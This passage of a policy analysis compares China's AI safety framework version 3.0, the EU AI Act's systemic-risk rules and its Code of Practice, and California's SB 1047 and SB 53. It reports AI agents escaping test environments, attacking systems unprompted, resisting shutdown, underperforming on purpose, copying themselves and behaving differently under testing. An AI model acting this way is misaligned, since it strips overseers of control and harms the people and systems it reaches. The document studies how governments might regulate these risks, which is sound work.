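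Agents get a risk category of their own, with four parts:

- abuse of identities and permissions, for example when an agent has more access than its task needs;
- errors in reasoning and planning, including misunderstood instructions and hijacked goals;
- tampering with the tools and services that an agent calls;
- false, stolen or corrupted memories.

Most of this is familiar computer security applied to a new kind of program. A less conventional entry, listed separately under cybersecurity, describes an agent that has a legitimate task but decides on its own to attack, and does so. No criminal is involved, so this is loss of control rather than misuse. The drafters blame weak constraints on behaviour, poor isolation of test environments and inadequate real-time monitoring. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text.

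The principle on preventing loss of control now mentions agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Zhong's commentary had used almost the same sentence seven weeks earlier, shortly after Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In that speech, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to watch its intrinsic and derivative risks. Version 3.0 also takes the wording of a guiding principle from one of his four points, on strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable. The phrase about human control reached the country's main AI risk document within two months of his speech, though this does not show what Xi privately believes.

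The same chapter calls promoting innovation the "first priority". The framework's stated purpose is to prevent risks, but the drafters do not suggest anywhere in their principles that a developer should stop or slow down. They propose grading risks by use, level of intelligence and scale of application, and matching the response to the grade.

### Weapons, open models and content

Version 1.0 already gave weapons more practical attention than loss of control. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, and classed this as a real-world application risk. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training and be able to trace what people use their systems for. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 covered catastrophic risks in more depth.

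Other parts of the Chinese government have addressed the subject piecemeal. The arms control white paper discussed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* raised the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but not the other weapons risks or cyberattack. By September 2026 the AI regulator had also flagged risks from AI in biology, according to the issue list of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Version 3.0 has the broader aim of studying principles that countries could agree on for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

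Both measures are weakest for open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. The developer cannot trace what users do with such a model, and users can fine-tune it on the data that the developer left out of training.

TC260 has become more explicit about this problem. Version 2.0 warned that criminals could use open-source technology to make "malicious models", though Sheehan and Singer thought its countermeasure was weak. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The same entry criticises closed models because one company designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. These faults are real but not equally serious in every case, since a developer can still repair a closed model after discovering that it helps people make pathogens.

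Beijing also has reasons largely unrelated to safety for favouring open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as a hedge against American restrictions on computing power, a market for Chinese chips and a way of spreading Chinese technical standards in developing countries. According to the paper, Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would treat models differently depending on their level of risk. Chinese developers also argue that open models help safety because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in lends this argument some support. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

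Every version has covered content risks. Version 1.0 opened its list of application risks with the safety of information and content, including threats to "ideological security". Version 3.0 warns that malicious instructions hidden in an input, or bad training data, can lead a model to produce illegal information. These warnings appear within a page or two of the ones about deceiving testers. TC260 treats illegal output and the deception of testers as faults in the same product, and sees no need for a separate category of frontier models to deal with the deception.

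### Which documents bind anyone

The framework is not binding, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He adds that it serves as a benchmark and that regulators may follow it when they supervise products. That could matter in time, but a company that ignores the framework's advice on shutdown commands faces no obstacle comparable to the filing requirement.

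Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC likes this arrangement because having TC260 update the framework every year lets the regulator keep its influence over AI safety without passing new binding law. A voluntary text is also quicker to change, and the drafters of version 3.0 needed only two months to take account of the July incidents.

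In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. They call on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. They also say users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Straits Times describes the guidelines as turning principles into more specific rules. The wording is more specific, but in China guidelines of this sort normally set policy and leave penalties to existing laws.

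Standards that could give the guidelines technical content are still at an early stage. A standards body published a 90-page report on agent safety that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. The first national standards on AI security, in 2025, similarly concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

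The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works through CAICT, a research institute under it. Since 2024, CAICT has published models' scores on its own safety benchmark, but a poor score carries no legal penalty. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) offers companies a plan of action for AI safety and acknowledges that testing is getting harder and that older management methods are poorly suited to AI.

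Export controls, by contrast, normally have the force of law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks in June 2026, led by the Ministry of Commerce, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Trivium China Podcast reported in July that the talks might lead to limits on sending model weights abroad. New controls followed in the autumn, and Concordia AI's October analysis said they were "not the end of open weight". Such controls could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but they apply only to what leaves China, so a company could run the same model on its own servers in Hangzhou without breaching them.

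A general AI law could fill the gap, but China does not have one, and its legislative plans in 2025 gave no sign of urgency about passing one. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. Research is an early stage, and his statement did not bind the legislature.

Legal scholars have also written their own draft laws, none of which has legal force. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 that would have required permits for AI on a "negative list". An updated expert draft, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, added protection for whistleblowers and extended ethics reviews to more projects. The whistleblower clause would be especially relevant to models that a company uses only internally. A group at Nanjing University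 has since produced a third model law.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, has no regulatory power either. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI but expect serious domestic obstacles.

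Geopolitechs predicted that a planned world AI organisation would overtake CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety. Later events partly support this prediction. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Version 3.0's principles on international cooperation name the new organisation but not CnAISDA. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the organisation aims to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries, so it may have to divide its attention between that goal and safety.

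### A disagreement within China

Several of the people most worried about losing control of AI have had access to China's leadership. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that recursively self-improving AI could escape control. In a speech in Davos earlier that year, one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

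Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control it.

Researchers of politics and law have proposed policies to address the worry. A scholar of international relations at Tongji University proposed treating existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Central Party School, asks planners to prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". Weng says ordinary risk management looks at a process and its result. He wants it to start with the people and companies responsible and to extend to the damage an accident passes on to later generations. His proposals include safety thresholds, plans for the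 worst case and spare capacity so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Weng was a doctoral student when he wrote the paper, so it has less authority than its Central Party School affiliation suggests.

Others see less urgency. In a safety report that Concordia AI covered in issue 24, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could bring a loss of control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Ranking by near-term likelihood works poorly if the damage is irreversible or if safeguards take years to develop. The same think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

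Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, is calm for a different reason. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he doubts Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into such risks yet. That was hard to reconcile with news in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the isolation of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident weakens the idea that only American laboratories have this problem, though one evasion in a test does not make a catastrophe likely.

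Some Chinese companies are aiming for the kind of self-improving AI that version 3.0 warns about. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blogger's survey of Chinese opinion, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To the blogger, Chinese companies seem to have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If so, many of them might not think the preface's warning applies to their own plans.

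In November 2026, Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A follow-up on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint.

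The passage is one sentence in a long article, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The next paragraph turns to the shortage of computing power and data in developing countries. Jacquesthibs also notes that some may take the original warning as the journal's own view, and that it did not call for slowing down. Calling the sentence a change of policy would overstate it, but a party journal would be unlikely to print it if the leadership considered the subject absurd.

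### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry issued a "sharp rebuke" to Amodei's new proposal to slow frontier AI development worldwide (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). TC260 published its warning about self-accelerating AI, the risk the proposal was meant to address, on the same day. The ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

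China can consistently fear loss of control and reject a slowdown. A slowdown would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead, and Amodei's essay had presented the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states. Lim attributes the refusal to Beijing's desire for an equal seat where countries set AI standards. An industry analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and says that the country is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

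Chinese commentary also tends to place the danger abroad. Zhong blames the Hugging Face break-in on an American policy that leaves safety to the market. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. This focus on foreign risks makes concern about AI easier to express in public, because it does not accuse any Chinese company, but it also makes the concern less useful within China.

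### Convergence, signalling or absorption

One interpretation is that Chinese and Western experts are coming to see the same problem. The best evidence is the detail of version 3.0, which includes behaviours that Western researchers also look for, such as resisting shutdown, underperforming on purpose and breaking out of a test. Zhong also explains the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. He concludes that making every sentence safe would not guarantee the safety of what an AI system ends up doing. His conclusion, which appeared on a party website, is close to the distinction between content safety and systemic risk.

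The language can also be read more sceptically, as diplomacy. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says that Beijing used earlier talks to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She proposes judging the next talks by whether technical experts attend. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks that China has little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety.

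TC260 certainly has foreign readers in mind. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an edition for European standards bodies, reproduces an English text that TC260 supplied, and version 3.0 includes a complete English translation. TC260 released version 3.0 ten days before Xi urged in Washington that AI stay "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. But the timing proves little, since TC260 also released the two earlier versions in September. Party journals and papers from the Central Party School are also unlikely to impress Americans.

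Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced slightly more than statements. In September, according to Lee, the White House announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", although jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting added little detail. Neither government agreed to slow down, but the incident channel could still be valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other.

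The third interpretation is that China is absorbing loss of control into its existing security system. A cybersecurity committee wrote the framework, which was released during cybersecurity week, and its treatment of agents concentrates on permissions, tools and memory. The risks it classes as inherent include foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, a national security concern unrelated to an AI escaping. The word *anquan* covers all of these. On this view, the authorities would monitor, warn about and contain an escaping agent as they would any other security incident.

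This interpretation fits the institutions best and is compatible with real concern. It explains why new dangers appear in documents from existing agencies, and why Beijing sees no need for a special legal category for frontier models. Diplomacy explains some of what officials say to foreigners, but much less of what the drafters wrote about shutdown scripts. The views of Chinese experts and the technical text do resemble Western thinking, but the rules that companies must follow do not yet reflect this.

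One advantage of absorption is that China's internet regulator can already inspect companies and demand information, which many governments cannot do. But a cybersecurity agency may look for an intruder or a faulty setting when the cause of a problem is how a company trained its model. An agency used to judging outputs may also be satisfied with a model that behaves well during a test, although version 3.0 warns that some models behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

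### Requiring plans for an emergency

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose using China's existing emergency management system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery and which the authorities are extending to AI. Several Western companies have voluntarily adopted frontier safety policies that tie safeguards to levels of capability. The researchers argue that such policies would provide the prevention and warning phases, and under their proposal China would make them mandatory.

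The two systems fit together well because both rely on thresholds and plans set in advance. If a test showed that a model could complete a serious cyberattack without help, a developer with such a policy would already know that it had to restrict access, secure the parameters and inform the authorities. It would not have to debate these steps while its competitors prepared their own releases. The existing Chinese standard on AI emergencies could include this procedure, but it would need a new section on frontier risks.

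The post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would serve the Communist Party's interests. A global catastrophe would harm China's people and its rulers, so a cheap measure that makes one less likely is worthwhile. Such rules would also make Chinese appeals for international cooperation more credible. American leaders have little reason to take those appeals seriously while Chinese frontier companies disclose less about safety than their American rivals. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of signalling, because a law that costs domestic companies money is harder to dismiss than a speech.

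The argument from self-interest is weaker than it seems, because every government would suffer in a global catastrophe and most have not passed such laws. Chinese officials may think the danger is remote, as the state-affiliated think tank did, or fear that new duties would hold back companies that are already short of chips. Frontier safety policies also leave much of the judgement to the developer, which chooses the tests and interprets the results.

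Zhang and colleagues want models tested before deployment. To also cover a company's internal use, the duty to test would have to begin no later than when the developer first gives a model tools and access to its internal systems.

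## The European Union's legal category of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act puts frontier models in their own category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and companies that provide them have had extra duties since August 2025. None of China's binding rules sets frontier models apart. The Act separates a model's abilities from its outputs more clearly than any other major law, although the category still covers some content harms.

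### What counts as systemic risk in the Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three tests. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

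The first test excludes many risks. A small image generator can make a sexual deepfake, so that risk is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models. Help with a pathogen qualifies if only the best models can give it, and so does an agent's ability to break out of a well-built test environment.

However, the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, describe systemic risk more broadly. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control". It also lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", which mostly concerns content safety.

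The definition is also nearly circular. A model belongs in the category because it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities. The definition lists broad areas such as public health but otherwise gives a company little idea of what to look for.

### How the category survived 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include general-purpose models. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts that legislators added them after generative AI spread. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for all foundation models. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising start-up in the field, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

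The December 2023 deal kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. It also let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. Narrowing the category probably helped to keep it in the Act. But the deal left the Act with very little detail, so the argument over what companies must do moved to the drafting of the code.

### Entering the category and contesting it

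A model enters the category if its capabilities are high enough or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model's capabilities are high enough if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 51* also allows a panel of independent scientists to prompt a designation by alerting the Commission.

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before anyone uses it.

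The provider can attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model could submit test scores showing that it is far behind the leading models. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category.

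A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Leading developers now replace their models so often that a model may no longer matter commercially by the time a request succeeds. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

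### The four added duties

*Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI;
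- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Under the Act, a European provider has to decide for itself how much risk is too much and then defend the decision. The Act bans no capability and requires no licence. It also sets no pass mark, whereas a Chinese company that files a chatbot knows what score it needs.

Companies that build products on a model can complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken these duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

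### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for providers of all general-purpose models. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is only for models with systemic risk. Every company that signs it must consider four named risks:

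- **CBRN:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

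Harmful manipulation is hard to classify as purely a content risk or a capability risk, as is the emotional dependence that China's rule on AI companions addresses. Each message may be polite, legal and even true, and the danger comes from a model's skill at adapting its arguments to each person over a long conversation.

Suppose a company has built a model to work as a coding agent and is considering the risk of loss of control. Under the chapter, the company would do roughly the following.

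1. **Identify.** The company writes scenarios. In one, the agent copies its own parameters to an outside server.
2. **Analyse.** It studies past incidents and tests the model with the tools that customers would give it. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must try to keep the model from deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely the scenario is and how bad it would be.
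3. **Decide whether to accept the risk.** It compares the results with measurable "tiers" of capability that it has defined in its own safety framework, and leaves a safety margin.
4. **Reduce the risk if it is too high.** The company holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards, and starts again from the first step.
5. **Report.** Before the model goes on the market, the AI Office receives the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

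Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. Exceptions include a model that is no more dangerous than another the company has already assessed.

The third step is the weakest because the company sets its own tiers. The chapter does not specify an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so a company under commercial pressure could choose a high limit. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* argued that an earlier draft left providers too much room for subjective judgement, and the final version still leaves them a lot. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework, so it can at least challenge the limit.

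The security rules also reflect this concern with capability. They list AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees. They exempt any model less capable than one already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because it may still be spreading.

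### Is the list too narrow?

In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected to a draft of the code that made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission that this "was never the intention" of the final deal. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the category, where capability is one of the tests, with the question of which risks providers should assess. In their view, the provider of any model in the category should assess every systemic risk the model poses, including interference in elections and discrimination.

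Recital 110 supports them, but the definition supports them less because it ties systemic risks to high-impact capabilities, and less advanced chatbots can also be biased.

The final code gave the negotiators part of what they wanted. When a company lists possible risks, it must now consider threats to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes, as well as illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It may conclude that these are not systemic risks for its model, but it cannot drop any of the four risks the code names.

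### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach" and that no Chinese company was among the first to sign.

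Meta refused to sign the code at all. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the finished code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act's negotiators, by contrast, had thought the draft demanded too little.

Meta still has to obey the Act, and must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. It gives up only convenience. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful, especially since the safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories with models in the systemic-risk category.

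### The same words in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online services, also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". CMPF, a media research centre in Florence, points out that this law, unlike the AI Act, never defines the term. The law instead lists areas of concern, including illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and the well-being of minors.

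| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of a general-purpose model | A very large platform or search engine |
| What triggers it | High capability, or a Commission decision | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Typical harms | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control | Illegal content, damage to elections, harm to minors |
| Where to look for them | Tests of the model | The design and use of the service |

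The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the duties fall on the platforms with the widest reach because they could have the most impact. A false rumour matters much more when a feed recommends it to millions of people than when it stays in one private conversation, even if the program behind the feed is simple. This makes the Digital Services Act much closer to content safety, though the Act also concerns how a company designs its service, not just individual posts.

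Under both laws, the company first assesses the dangers of its own product, and the regulator then judges whether the company has done enough. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the two laws as examples of a single regulatory approach.

OpenAI now has duties under both. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline.

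A social network with 60 million users in the EU might add a chatbot built on its own frontier model. If the chatbot gives people the wrong date for an election, or draws teenagers into conversations about self-harm, the network has to deal with that under the Digital Services Act. If the same model can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software, that risk falls under the AI Act, because it comes from the model's capabilities and would exist even if the network had few users.

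Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. When a very large platform builds a model into its service, the platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act should normally satisfy the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. This approach is sensible for false election dates, which the platform would have studied anyway. But it is risky for hacking, because a company that examines only how people use its chatbot may never identify what the model could do with better tools.

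### Labels, new bans and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act also has content rules that apply to models of any size. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative systems must mark outputs as artificial in a form that software can read. People and businesses that use AI to publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) notes that the term "deepfake" covers places, objects and events as well as people. A realistic fake picture of a flooded railway station could therefore need a label.

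The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed several dates. Its longest delay is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based mainly on use, for example in hiring or policing. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the rules for those uses will apply from December 2027. Other high-risk rules will apply from 2028.

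The amendments made only small changes to the rules on marking AI content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. The duty to disclose deepfakes was not delayed and took effect in August.

The package also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans address sexual deepfakes much more directly than the systemic risk category does, because they apply to small, cheap image generators as well as to frontier models.

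The amendments postponed many of the rules about how people use AI and tightened the rules on the worst kinds of content, but did not change the classification rules for systemic risk.

### The Commission's powers

Providers of models in this category had duties for the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now obtain access to models, evaluate them, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

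Restricting a model may be less effective than it sounds. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, who points out that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators look at what would prevent the next incident, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

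### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The agents that broke out of their developers' tests in 2026 exposed a gap, or at least an ambiguity, in how the Act treats unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under a literal reading, an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model, so its developer has none of the duties in Article 55, even if the model hacks into another company during a test.

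The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support its view. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, and Article 52 requires a company to give notice as soon as it knows that its model will qualify. Neither provision is conclusive, because a company could reply that Article 55 requires it to consider how it developed a model when it assesses the finished product, and that the duty to notify in Article 52 is not a duty to control risks.

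Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He calls the AI Act product legislation. The Commission's strongest powers fit that description, since it makes little sense to recall a product that nobody outside the company has received.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can count as having placed a model on the market by building it into a system that it puts into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but not those that use models with systemic risk. A frontier model that staff use every day as a research assistant could therefore come under the Act before any customer sees it. It is harder to describe a model as being in service if it is only being used in a sealed test.

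The exemption also doesn't cover a model that is already on sale, because its wording applies only before release. The Commission is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their escaped agents (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Its case would be strongest where the agent ran on a released model. For an unreleased model, it may have to persuade a court that its reading of the whole Act outweighs the literal definition.

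Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, in which they promise to assess and reduce risks throughout development. That promise applies to unreleased models more clearly than the Act does. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

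## State and federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's systemic-risk category. By December 2026 Congress had passed a law on sexual deepfakes but none on frontier models, so the binding rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. Lawmakers have addressed content safety and systemic risk in separate bills, which have attracted different supporters. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the best-known attempt at a law on frontier models. He also signed two measures that month protecting performers from deepfakes, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

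### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

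The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that it dealt with harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, as the title of Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) suggests.

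Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. According to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*, he thought the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system and wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

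The complaint about settings is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on how a model is used. The complaint about smaller models is a strange reason for a veto, since it supports covering more models rather than none.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on the report of the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing the first. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

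After the complaint about stringent standards, the legislature set hardly any in SB 53. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the state does not prescribe what they must do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law also requires reports, which should provide some of the evidence that had been called for. It does little about smaller models beyond a legislative finding that they may become dangerous and that further laws may then be necessary. Because of its revenue test, SB 53 is if anything narrower than the bill Newsom had called too narrow, so the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than which models the law covered.

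The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
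- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form and falls in a company's share price. Its wording on cyberattacks also leaves a gap, because an attack on a hospital may fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model and is therefore supervising it. The same criminal's use of the model to make a nerve agent would be covered.

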